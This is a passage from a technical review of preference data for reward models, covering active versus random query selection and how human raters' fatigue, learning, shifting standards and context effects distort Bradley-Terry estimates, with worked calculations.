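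The choice of rule matters even with the same pool and the same raters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested three selection rules with each of five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty, on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 queries each. Expected information gain was the only rule that did at least about as well as random selection with all five, and its advantage was statistically clear with only three. The paper's own method predicted preferences best or jointly best, but gained almost nothing from selecting queries. With random queries, it did better than a standard ensemble with selected ones. A team with a poor model of uncertainty might therefore gain more from improving that model than from selecting queries.

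The results also depend on whether the data is used for fine-tuning or for training a reward model. InfoMax did worse than random selection for fine-tuning but slightly better for reward models, though the latter difference fell just short of statistical significance. DeltaQwen was best for fine-tuning and far worse than random selection for reward models. For a team that wants a reward model, the last column of the table is the relevant one, and random selection is a strong competitor there. Melikidze and colleagues think that variety matters more for reward models than large gaps do. This fits the results of Shen and colleagues, whose D-optimal rules also spread queries across features.

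Some reported savings include gains from changes other than selection. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report matching offline training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. For each prompt, their method samples 16 responses and asks about the pair on which 100 small reward networks disagree most, measured by the variance of their predicted probabilities. But it also keeps updating the language model as answers arrive, whereas in offline training every response comes from the original model. The fair comparison for selection is with another of their methods, which also updates continuously but asks about two of the 16 responses at random. Both methods beat offline training, and the one that selects pairs by disagreement did better, but Asghari and colleagues give no separate figure for the labels that selection saved. Their thousandfold saving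 at a million labels is an extrapolation.

### Who gave the answers

None of these five main comparisons between adaptive and random selection used live raters.

| Study | Source of the answers | Adaptive against random selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 judges | No consistent gain |
| Lin and colleagues | Reward models trained on human answers | Higher average reward |
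| Melikidze and colleagues | A language model that scored each response | Two rules better, three worse after fine-tuning |
| Zhou and Biyik | A formula applied to known rewards, with some errors | Clear gain in three of five methods using information gain |
| Asghari and colleagues | A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better, by an unstated number of labels |

A simulated rater of this kind meets the fixed-rater assumptions by construction. Asghari and colleagues' simulator computes two scores, converts them into a choice probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and draws a choice at random using that probability. The probability for a given pair is the same at the first query and the twenty-thousandth, regardless of which queries came before. Simulated answers can be wrong, as 5 to 15% were in Zhou and Biyik's tests, but the error rate for a given pair does not change with fatigue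 or practice.

Stored human answers, which Zhao and Jun used, as did Liu and colleagues, have a related problem. The raters may well have been tired when they gave those answers, but they saw the queries in the original order, and their answers don't change when a program replays them in an adaptive order. If the new order put fifty difficult comparisons in a row, a live rater might start to skim, but the stored answers would not reflect that.

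This could change the result of a comparison. Suppose adaptive selection gets twice as much information per answer from a simulated rater by choosing close pairs. If a long run of close pairs lowers a live rater's β by 30%, each answer near 50–50 carries 0.7², or 0.49, times the information, and the advantage disappears. Practice could instead raise β and make the advantage larger than it was in simulation.

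Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, recommend simulated answers for cheap and systematic comparisons, but argue that simulation is not enough because it misses fatigue, distraction and growing experience, among other things. Adaptive selection puts questions in a non-random order, and they warn that such an order can systematically lower the quality of the later labels.

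### Studies with live participants

Three studies from 2026 did collect answers from people, but none asked about text. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants answered ten queries about a robot's behaviour in each of two tasks, and a program updated its posterior after every answer. The experiment tested whether a better prior helped and whether telling participants what the robot still needed to learn helped. *CRED* (2026) compared three ways of generating queries about a robot's movements, with six queries per task. Participants found the new method's queries easier to evaluate and less mentally demanding. The researchers limited the study to three conditions to avoid tiring participants.

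*Beyond Labels* (2026) looked at how much information different kinds of question provide for the time they take. Participants judged the beauty of images, either by selecting from a set or by ranking it. After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks, 83 participants remained for selection and 63 for ranking. Measuring time is useful because a question that provides twice the information but takes three times as long to answer provides less information per minute. But removing inattentive people also removes some of the behaviour that a rating campaign has to cope with.

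The two robot studies are also unlikely to reveal changes in the rater. Six or ten queries per task are too few to show what happens over weeks of rating. To check the learned rewards against a known answer, the researchers also told or showed participants what the robot should value. People working to a given standard have less reason to change their own.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested both adaptive and random selection of language-model response pairs on live raters. Such a test would need a separate group of raters for each method, because fatigue from one method's questions would also affect answers to the other's. Bıyık and colleagues mixed questions from their two methods within each session, which is a fair way to compare how easy individual questions are but hides any difference in how much the methods tire people.

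## How human raters change while they rate

During a rating campaign, people tire, get better at the task, become stricter or more lenient, make up opinions on things they had never considered, and let one answer influence the next. Psychologists have measured several of these changes in simple tasks with known right answers. There is much less evidence from people who rate language-model responses, and most of it shows only that raters are inconsistent, not that they change.

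### Inconsistent answers from a stable rater

An obvious way to check whether raters' judgments change is to ask them the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of this kind. Participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, with one response in each pair written with access to personal information about them and the other without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

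A rater whose preferences stay the same can still contradict herself, so reversals on about a third of the pairs don't show that people changed their minds. If she picks the response she likes better with a probability of 0.8, she makes the same choice twice 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04). The same calculation puts the probability of picking the preferred response at 0.85 for the "much better" pairs and 0.71 for the "slightly better" ones. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%.

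A rater whose preferences drift agrees with her earlier answers less often as the gap between ratings grows, even after allowing for the effects of memory. Her later answers may also lean in one direction, for example towards shorter responses. The study used a single gap of three days and reports no such lean, so it measures only inconsistency, not drift.

Raters answer some questions more consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. No second rating differed from the first by more than one point. Agreement between people was much lower, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) of only 0.37 for overall similarity. One point is a generous margin, though, since on a five-point preference scale it would turn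 "slightly better" into "about the same".

### Lapses and fatigue

Fatigue breaks the second fixed-rater assumption if it lowers β or raises the lapse rate λ.

There is little direct evidence on fatigue in preference labelling. No published study seems to have tracked how people's accuracy or self-agreement changes over weeks of comparing language-model responses. The closest evidence comes from simpler labelling tasks and is mixed.

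In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues studied three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The students worked through seven batches over about two months. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Most of the extra disagreement was about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. The students disagreed hardly more about long tweets than short ones, so length does not explain the decline.

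The students also gave longer runs of the same label as the work went on, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign of labelling on autopilot. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. This is weak evidence, because labels drawn at random in the dataset's final proportions would give runs averaging about 1.6.

Timing predicted agreement best. When all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, agreement was 0.98, and when they were more than a day apart it was 0.65. Each student's standards may have varied from day to day, but the late batches were also the ones that the students spread over the most days, and agreement dropped most sharply as end-of-quarter tests and deadlines approached. At 10 or 20 seconds per tweet, three people can finish the same one within a minute only if they move through the batch almost in step. Perhaps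 they were sitting together and some of the early agreement came from talking. The decline is real, but the data can't separate the effects of fatigue, competing work, shifting standards and no longer working together.

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) reports the opposite result for crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Workers who completed large numbers of tasks kept a steady percentage of correct answers, though the researchers had expected quality to fall as they tired. Those who got bored may have left early, so the finding applies best to people who choose to stay. The tasks also had correct answers, and a worker can keep answering easy questions correctly long after she has stopped thinking carefully about close ones.

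Averages can also hide a collapse in one person's performance. In *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* (Jones, Moore and colleagues, 2015), 13 people listened for fluctuations in the loudness of a noise, 600 times a session for seven sessions. One of them had the best threshold in the first session, but by the seventh, that person's answers bore no detectable relation to the sounds. The researchers attributed this to lost concentration and dropped the person from the analysis. In a rating campaign, the first week's results would have made the same person look like one of the most reliable raters.

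The rate at which preference raters lapse is also uncertain. Christiano and colleagues assumed 10%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments, or 16%, because of failed attention checks, incomplete response pairs or other abnormal behaviour. That figure includes faulty questions and misses careless answers from people who passed the checks, so it is not a lapse rate.

### Learning the task

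Practice breaks the second assumption in the other direction, by raising β. In *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations*, volunteers who had already done 64 practice trials took three tests of the same ability in a row, in sessions of up to an hour. The researchers measured the just-noticeable difference (the smallest difference people could reliably detect), which is inversely proportional to the slope β.

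Volunteers' discrimination threshold, the smallest difference they could reliably detect, did not change when they judged the size of a disk in the centre of their vision. It shrank when they judged the tilt of a pattern off to one side or which of two patterns had appeared first. In the timing task, the threshold fell from about 30 milliseconds in the first test to 23 in the third, so β rose by about a third. Since the information in an answer near the point of indifference is proportional to β², each such answer carried roughly three quarters more information at the end of the hour than at the beginning. The average point of indifference did not change significantly in any of the three tasks, so there was no clear sign that volunteers had moved their criterion.

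Only the easiest task showed no learning, and comparing two long answers to a legal question is more like the harder tasks. A new rater has to learn what the guidelines mean, where chatbots tend to go wrong and how to spot an invented reference. Nobody seems to have measured how much this learning raises β for language-model responses. The students who labelled Setswana tweets got faster, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. The biggest gain in speed came between the first two batches, when agreement was still high, so that gain probably came from practice rather than carelessness.

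Learning can also break the first assumption. A rater who learns that invented references are common may start to care more about references, so her scores change along with her β.

### Shifting standards

The first assumption also covers the criterion c, which often moves in the laboratory. In the experiment with fluctuating noise, new listeners said "yes, it fluctuated" about 62% of the time when an unbiased listener would have said yes half the time. The bias faded with practice, and after 1,200 trials Jones and colleagues could no longer detect it.

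The change in bias hid some of the learning. Early on, listeners detected many faint fluctuations only because they said yes so often, which made their first thresholds look better than they were. When Jones and colleagues corrected for this, the improvement in thresholds was 52% larger. An analyst who assumed a constant criterion would have mistaken the listeners' early readiness to say yes for good hearing.

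These listeners were told after every trial whether they had been right, but raters of text usually aren't. Gao, Chen and Rahnev (2024), in *Dynamics of sensory and decisional biases in perceptual decision making*, found a shift in people who got no feedback. They asked 27 people whether either of two faces had been physically distorted. On half the trials, 14 other pairs of faces flashed by first, which produces an illusion that makes ordinary faces look grotesque. At first, people said "distorted" far more often on these trials than on the others. The experiment had 160 trials in ten blocks, and the difference had disappeared by the last three blocks.

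In a separate experiment, 20 people rated only how distorted the faces looked, and the illusion did not weaken. Gao and colleagues conclude that people kept seeing the distortion but learned to discount it when they answered. The participants knew about the illusion beforehand, so they had a reason to correct for it. A rater who realises that a confident tone has been swaying her might also start to correct for it, changing her answers even though the responses still come across to her as they did before.

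Raters' standards may also rise because the system they are rating improves. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined recordings from 50 people who watched a program learn three computer games and rated its behaviour continuously for five or ten minutes per game. They hypothesise that people first reward the program for exploring and later expect it to head for the goal. Their plots show near-identical clips that received very different ratings at different times.

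The plots are good evidence of inconsistency, but they don't show that ratings of the same behaviour fell as the program improved. Distraction or slow reactions could scatter the ratings just as widely. Ji and Chen's remedy gives their explanation some indirect support. They turn the ratings into preferences by comparing only clips from the same five seconds. Suppose a viewer gives exploring 0.6 in the first minute, then in the eighth minute gives exploring −0.2 and heading for the goal 0.3. Comparing ratings across minutes would suggest that she prefers exploring, even though her eighth-minute ratings show that she now prefers heading for the goal. When Ji and Chen removed the five-second limit, the program learned less well. Shifting standards would explain this, although clips from the same few seconds may also be easier to compare for other reasons.

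Pairwise queries give some protection for the same reason. A rater who becomes stricter about everything lowers both responses' scores by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. But if she becomes stricter about one thing, such as unsupported medical claims, she may reverse her choice when only one response contains such a claim. This is a real possibility in long campaigns, where the team keeps replacing the responses with better ones from newer models.

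### Answers made up on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the answers used to train reward models do not express any preference, constant or changing. They build on two older ideas. Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when the same people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were barely related. Survey researchers use the term non-attitude for an answer from someone who has no opinion. Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference carries some information, but wording the question differently can bring other considerations to mind and produce a different answer.

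Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of both in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were. Fifteen points is roughly one standard deviation of a person's score differences, so a fair number of pairs would differ by that much even if scores only varied randomly around stable values.

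Neither percentage reliably measures how often raters contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical responses, and a rater can reasonably give different scores to different responses. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In a check in the same paper that used the same similarity threshold but a pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, the rate was 54.9%.

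The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. In four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other, so different scores may be right. The other three pairs made the same request in different words. On those, 70.8% of the paired ratings differed by 15 points or less, 12.5% by 16 to 30, and 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average ratings for the two were 79.6 and 64.7. Random carelessness would largely cancel out in an average over 91 people, so the wording probably affected the ratings.

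The strictest test used 44 cases in which the same person scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
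| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as not reading the response | 4 | A response that only repeats the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63 and 85 |

These 44 cases cannot show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers picked them for being inconsistent. The sorting is also partly circular. The researchers classed a case as a non-attitude when they could not imagine a stable preference about its content, and all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, ended up in that class. People in PRISM also often scored several responses to the same prompt, so the same greeting might have scored 10 next to a more charming response and 100 next to a broken one.

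The cases do not show drift either. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report whether second scores tended to be higher or lower than first ones, or whether the difference grew with the time between them. A person who gives one greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 may have been equally erratic all along.

### The direction of the errors

Random errors would matter less if they cancelled out across raters, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they lean towards leniency. They base this on a different measure. For each person and each theme of harm, such as privacy, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio of 0.5 means that a person's ratings vary half as much within the theme as they do in general. People with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than people above it.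 The correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65.

A person can have a high ratio without being inconsistent, because prompts about privacy differ in how harmful they are. Someone who gives 20 to a question about privacy law and 95 to a request for a stranger's address gets a higher ratio and a lower average than someone who gives 95 to every privacy prompt, and may be the more careful rater. The correlation could partly reflect how finely people distinguish between cases.

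Ghafouri and colleagues used the same ratio to filter raters in a simulation. Panels of five raters decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. The researchers report that filtering out the people with high ratios flips the decision for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix gives counts of 17 flipped prompts when the panels come only from the low-ratio half and 11 when they come only from the high-ratio half. When raters split almost evenly on a prompt, swapping any five for another five can change the majority, so not every flip shows that inconsistent raters had distorted the label. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

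### Objections to the case against raters

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that giving each rater or each item its own noise level, as existing statistical tools can, is not enough, because a noise parameter does not distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences. They say a team should discard a non-attitude but respond to a constructed preference by asking a better question. They accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is worth training on.

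For pairwise queries, the statistician is right about non-attitudes. A rater who has no preference and picks at random fits the Bradley-Terry model with two equal scores, and she breaks none of the fixed-rater assumptions. Her answers cost money and provide little information, but they aren't misleading. Constructed preferences are the greater threat because they break the first assumption even without drift. If a rater's score for a response depends on the wording of the prompt or on what she was just thinking about, no single number can describe that score, even within one afternoon.

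Such errors average out in large datasets if they are random, but the reactor prompts suggest that some are shared. If most raters react to the same wording in the same way, adding more raters will make the average more precise without removing the error.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that simple inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with content and wording. They also tried to predict each person's ratio from age, education, income, politics and other traits, and found almost no relationship. A team therefore can't solve the problem by recruiting different people.

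They concede more on the practical objections. They accept that full testing is expensive, but think a small set of repeated questions would be informative, and they leave open how small it could be. They argue that human feedback remains central to safety training, personalization and evaluation, even as AI systems learn from other signals. They also agree that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across datasets or how much they harm the finished models.

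### Effects of earlier questions

Earlier questions can break the third assumption, that answers are independent. Jones and colleagues tested for this with an impossible task. Thirty people heard 500 pairs of tones and had to pick the higher or the louder one. The two tones in each pair were always identical, and the program marked answers correct or incorrect at random.

People had no overall preference for the first or the second tone, but they tended to repeat an answer the program had marked correct and to switch after one it had marked wrong. The tendency to repeat grew stronger with each further identical answer marked correct. Because these preferences for "first" or "second" depend on earlier answers and feedback, they cancel out over a whole session, and the usual measures of bias don't detect them. A single earlier answer and its feedback had a small effect, explaining 3.3% of the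 variation in the next answer on average.

The effect also appeared with tones that differed. Ten people made 3,850 judgments each over four sessions. The bias that each repeated answer added was about two thirds smaller in the second half than in the first. Jones and colleagues estimate that this reduction accounted for at least 13% of the apparent improvement in hearing. An apparent rise in β can therefore be partly due to a person learning to ignore the previous question.

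Listeners comparing two tones and raters comparing two responses both choose between two options, but the listeners' habits depended on feedback. Most raters never learn whether an answer was "right", so they have less reason to repeat a choice that was correct last time. A team that regularly scores its raters against reference answers would recreate the experiment's feedback conditions.

An earlier question may also leave the rater with a new preference, not just tilt the next answer. That would break the fourth assumption, that asking changes nothing. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that this happens, and describe human values as changing and partly formed by the asking. Their data cannot test this because all their raters were asked the earlier questions. A proper test would randomly assign raters to two groups, giving one a week of queries about citations and the other a week of queries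 about something else. Both groups would then judge the same new pairs. Without the second group, researchers could not tell whether a rater's taste for citations came from the queries or would have developed anyway.

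## What a changing rater does to the estimates

Nobody seems to have measured how much raters usually change over a campaign, but an analyst can calculate how a given change would affect the estimates. The analyst may estimate the rater's average preference correctly but trust the estimate too much. The estimate of choice sensitivity, β, may also be wrong, or the reward model may rank responses in the wrong order. These errors can occur even when the queries are in random order, and adaptive selection adds others.

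### A threshold that drifts

Doll and colleagues simulated people detecting electrical pulses, in sessions of about 240 pulses each. They kept the slope constant and varied only the threshold, which started at 0.3 milliamperes. In one scenario it stayed there, in another it rose by 0.1 milliamperes a minute, and in the other two it rose by up to 1 milliampere along curves that were steep at first and then levelled off.

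Doll and colleagues compared three ways of analysing the answers. The static method fits one threshold and one slope to the whole session. The relaxed method lets the threshold change linearly. The tracking method refits the curve in a moving window of 25 answers and averages the results. They tested each method on four kinds of threshold and simulated each of the 12 combinations 10,000 times.

All three methods gave a threshold close to the true average. But the static method underestimated the slope whenever the threshold drifted. The relaxed method did so only when the drift was curved, and the tracking method did not underestimate it. This happens because someone whose threshold is rising will feel a pulse of 0.5 milliamperes early in the session and miss the same pulse later. A static fit has to account for both answers with one curve, and a shallow curve makes both likely.

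Doll and colleagues also applied the methods to two real people, each tested for ten minutes. The slopes are per milliampere.

| | Person A | Person B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold, static method | 0.56 mA | 0.31 mA |
| Threshold from start to end, relaxed method | 0.09 to 0.95 mA | 0.18 to 0.44 mA |
| Slope, static method | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Slope, relaxed method | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| Slope, tracking method | 16 | 13 |

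For person A, the static slope is about a tenth of the tracked one. For person B, allowing a straight-line drift hardly helped, because the threshold rose to 0.45 milliamperes in the first five minutes, fell to 0.25 by the eighth, and then rose again.

The researchers picked two people whose thresholds had visibly moved, so these cases cannot show how common such drift is. Drift alone also does not explain the whole difference. If person B's true slope was 13 and the threshold moved evenly across the same range, a static fit should still have given a slope of 10 or 11. The rest probably comes from the choice of pulses, which followed the threshold up and down. Doll and colleagues also warn that the three methods might disagree about the threshold itself with fewer than about 50 answers.

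### The same drift in a rater

A rater's point of indifference can drift too. Suppose a rater with β = 4 compares responses that cite sources (A) with responses that don't (B). At the start of the campaign she favors citations, and her criterion c, the score advantage A needs for her to be indifferent, is −0.5. As she tires of citations, c rises at a constant rate, reaching 0.5 by the end. The queries come in random order.

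Consider the pairs in which A scores higher by 0.5. She picks A with a probability of 0.98 at the start, 0.88 halfway through and 0.50 at the end. An analyst who doesn't know about the drift will arrive at the wrong β as follows:

1. The quantity β(r_A − r_B − c) falls evenly from 4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4 to 4 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.
2. The average of 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), as u runs evenly from 0 to 4, is (ln(1 + e⁴) − ln(1 + e⁰)) / 4. This is (4.018 − 0.693) / 4, or 0.831, so she picks A on about 83% of these pairs.
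3. The analyst assumes that c was zero throughout and looks for the β that gives 0.831 at a difference of 0.5. The logarithm of the odds, ln(0.831 / 0.169), is 1.59. Dividing by 0.5 gives a β of about 3.2.

The average is below the halfway value of 0.88 because the curve levels off near 1. Her early fondness for citations raises the probability by only 0.10, while her later dislike lowers it by 0.38.

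If c moves twice as far, from −1 to 1, u runs from 6 to −2. The average is (6.002 − 0.127) / 8, or 0.734, and the estimated β is only about 2.0. The table gives the same calculation for pairs with larger score differences.

| Difference in score | Estimated β, no drift | Estimated β, c from −0.5 to 0.5 | Estimated β, c from −1 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 3.19 | 2.03 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.44 | 2.36 |
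| 2 | 4.00 | 3.70 | 3.04 |

The estimate of β depends on which pairs the analyst uses, so no single β fits all the answers and the static model is misspecified. It still gets the average point of indifference right. When the two scores are equal, the rater picks A exactly half the time over the whole campaign, as she would if c had always been zero.

The effect of a wrong β depends on how the team uses the scores. If the analyst sets β to 1, as is usual, the error shows up in the scores instead, and the differences between them shrink by a fifth in the milder case and by about half in the other. The order of the responses stays the same because every difference shrinks by the same proportion. But reinforcement learning weighs the scores against a penalty for straying from the starting model, and halving every score has the same effect as doubling that penalty. The language model would then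 learn less from the raters than the team intended.

If the analyst estimates a separate β for each rater, a change in a rater's taste will lower her estimated β, as if she had become careless. If the analyst estimates this rater's β at 2 when it is 4, he will credit her answers on pairs near 50–50 with a quarter of the information they carry. A method that chooses raters by their β would then stop sending her close pairs, even though she is as discerning as ever at any given moment.

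Doll and colleagues held the slope constant and left the effects of a changing slope to later work. A changing slope does less damage when the rater's criterion stays at zero. If her β falls evenly from 4 to 2 as she tires, the same calculation at a difference of 0.5 gives 2.95, close to the true average of 3. But a static fit gives her first and last answers equal weight, even though near 50–50 the first carries four times as much information as the last.

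A moving criterion can also lead an analyst to blame the wrong assumption. In *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of 50 people who made 5,000 choices each. The criterion wandered at random, and earlier answers had no influence on later ones. An analysis that assumed a fixed criterion estimated the average criterion accurately but underestimated the slope. It also incorrectly estimated that people tended to repeat their previous answers. Someone whose criterion stays low for a while says yes many times in a row, which looks as if each yes prompted the next. The analyst would conclude that answers were not independent (the third fixed-rater assumption), when in fact preferences were not constant (the first).

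### Margins of error that are too small

Fründ, Haenel and Wichmann (2011), in *Inference for psychometric functions in the presence of nonstationary behavior*, simulated observers who learned during the test or whose performance fluctuated. The usual confidence intervals were too narrow, and collecting more trials did not fix this.

Suppose a rater picks the response with citations half the time in the long run, but the probability varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.1. An analyst collects all the answers on one day and treats them as independent draws with the long-run probability. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true long-run probability. Collecting more answers that day can't bring it below 0.1, because they all share that day's deviation from the long-run probability.

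| Answers in one day | Standard error the analyst computes | Actual standard error | How often a "95%" interval contains the long-run average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.100 | 0.140 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.111 | 62% |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.103 | 37% |
| 1,600 | 0.013 | 0.101 | 19% |

If all the answers come from one day, the actual error never falls below 0.1, because even an unlimited number of answers would reveal only that day's preference. The error the analyst calculates keeps shrinking as answers are added, so the interval becomes less trustworthy. Spreading the answers over more days reduces the actual error. If the rater gives 400 answers over 16 days, 25 a day, it is 0.035, provided that her preference on one day is unrelated to her preference on the next.

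Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016), in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, built this kind of variation into the model. The standard model is binomial, meaning that every answer to the same stimulus has the same probability p, independently of the others. Their beta-binomial model divides the trials into blocks and lets the probability differ between blocks. In each block it comes from a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with mean p and variance η²p(1 − p). The share of "yes" answers in a block of N trials then varies more than the binomial model predicts, and its variance is larger by a factor of

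1 + (N − 1)η²

The rater in the example has an η of 0.2, so with 100 answers in a day the factor is 4.96 and the interval should be √4.96, or about 2.2, times as wide. The analyst estimates η from the data along with the threshold and slope. Fründ and colleagues had instead proposed widening the intervals after the fit, by an amount that depends on how widely the answers scatter around the curve. In their simulations this worked almost regardless of the number of trials or how the observer changed.

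Schütt and colleagues tested their model on simulated observers. When η was 0.2, the 95% intervals contained the true value 92 to 97% of the time. When η was 0.5, the intervals for the threshold contained it only around 80% of the time in some designs, because their default prior gives such large values of η low probability. These values seem to be rare in trained observers. In 489 real data sets on how well people see contrast, η was practically zero in 293, around 0.2 in a few, and never above 0.35.

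The correction widens the intervals but leaves the flattened curve as it is. When Schütt and colleagues simulated an observer whose threshold wandered, the curve that best fitted the pooled answers was 3 to 26% wider than the observer's curve at any one moment. They treated this wider curve as correct when they checked their intervals. A large η also doesn't show what caused the variation, which could be fatigue, learning or a change in standards.

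The model can also miss a steady change. If an observer improves throughout the test and the analyst pools the early and late trials at each stimulus strength into one block, each block shows average performance. The blocks then lie close to the fitted curve, and η comes out near zero. *Constrained Maximum Likelihood and Bootstrap Inference*, a guide to an earlier version of the same group's psignifit software, plots the errors of the fit in the order of the blocks, where learning appears as an upward trend.

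Blocks of a single trial contain no information about η. If the probability of answering A is 0.4 in half the blocks and 0.6 in the other half, single answers will be split evenly, just as they would be if it were always 0.5. Rating campaigns usually have this problem because they ask each query only once. An analyst could treat each rater's day as a block, but the queries in it would all be different, so the analyst would have to predict the number of A's with the reward model, which may be wrong.

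### Wrong rankings

Whether a ranking is wrong depends on whether it should reflect the rater's average preferences over the campaign or her current ones. The rater who stopped liking citations had an average criterion of zero. A static fit recovers that average, but it is half a point off her current criterion. Suppose a response with citations scores 0.3 higher than one without. The reward model ranks it first, but by the end of the campaign the rater would pick the response without citations 69% of the time.

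A static fit can also produce a ranking that is wrong by both standards. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when answers depend on a hidden context, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response wins against the others. A hidden context is anything that affects the answers but that the reward model has no information about, so it can be when a rater answered as well as who she is. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) specifies that the Borda count result holds in the limit of unlimited comparisons, for a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores.

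Suppose a rater compares three answers to a question about headaches. X includes a safety warning, Y is plain, and Z is a long-winded version of Y. For the first 40% of the campaign she finds warnings tiresome and ranks the answers Y, Z, X. Then she reads about a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, and for the remaining 60% she ranks them X, Y, Z. She always picks the answer she ranks higher, and each pair comes up equally often throughout.

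| | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Y | 40% | | 100% | 0.70 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | | 0.20 |

The reward model ranks Y first, even though X is the rater's current favourite and beat Y in most comparisons between the two. Y ranks first because it always beat Z. Without Z in the pool, the model would have ranked X first, so the order of two responses can depend on a third.

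More data would not correct this. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) points out that a Bradley-Terry model may fail to recover the true choice probabilities when they don't have the form it assumes. In this example, the fitted scores imply that the rater picks Y over X 58% of the time, but she did so 40% of the time. An analyst who compared the two figures would notice a problem, but most campaigns have too few answers about any one pair to make the comparison.

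### When drift does little harm

Small changes in the criterion have a very small effect on β. Fründ, Wichmann and Macke (2014), in *Quantifying the effect of intertrial dependence on perceptual decisions*, derive an approximate formula for this. If the criterion, multiplied by β, varies with a standard deviation of σ, then

estimated β ≈ true β / √(1 + πσ²/8)

For the rater whose criterion c moved from −0.5 to 0.5, σ is 1.15 and the formula gives 3.24, close to the 3.19 calculated above. If her criterion had moved a quarter as far, the estimate would have been 3.94, an error of less than 2%. When the drift is small, halving it cuts the error to about a quarter.

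In the same study, researchers analysed 187,051 answers from 22 people in experiments on vision and hearing, and found that earlier trials influenced later answers in 19 of them. On difficult trials, this influence made up 14% of the variation that the model attributed to the stimulus and earlier trials together. Yet correcting for it changed the estimated thresholds by only 3% on average.

Wallis, Baker and colleagues (2013), in *The slope of the psychometric function and non-stationarity of thresholds*, found similarly mild effects over several days. Two experienced observers, both co-authors, completed 12 sessions with each of 14 visual patterns. The standard deviation of their thresholds between sessions was about 9% for one and 12% for the other. The average slope was 2.78 when all sessions were pooled and 3.16 when each session was fitted separately.

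The true slope was probably in between, because pooling underestimates the slope and separate fits overestimate it. In simulations with a stable observer and a true slope of 3, fitting short sessions separately gave 3.3. Wallis and colleagues concluded that pooling was slightly better for observers as steady as theirs. But they warned that people who were less experienced or tested over a longer period might drift more, and many raters are new to the task and work on it for weeks.

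Even large drift can be harmless if it is symmetric around the rater's average, the team wants only that average, and the team spreads each kind of query evenly over the campaign. If the rater who tired of citations had answered all her medical queries in the first week and all her legal ones in the last, the fitted reward model would wrongly represent her as valuing citations in medicine and disliking them in law.

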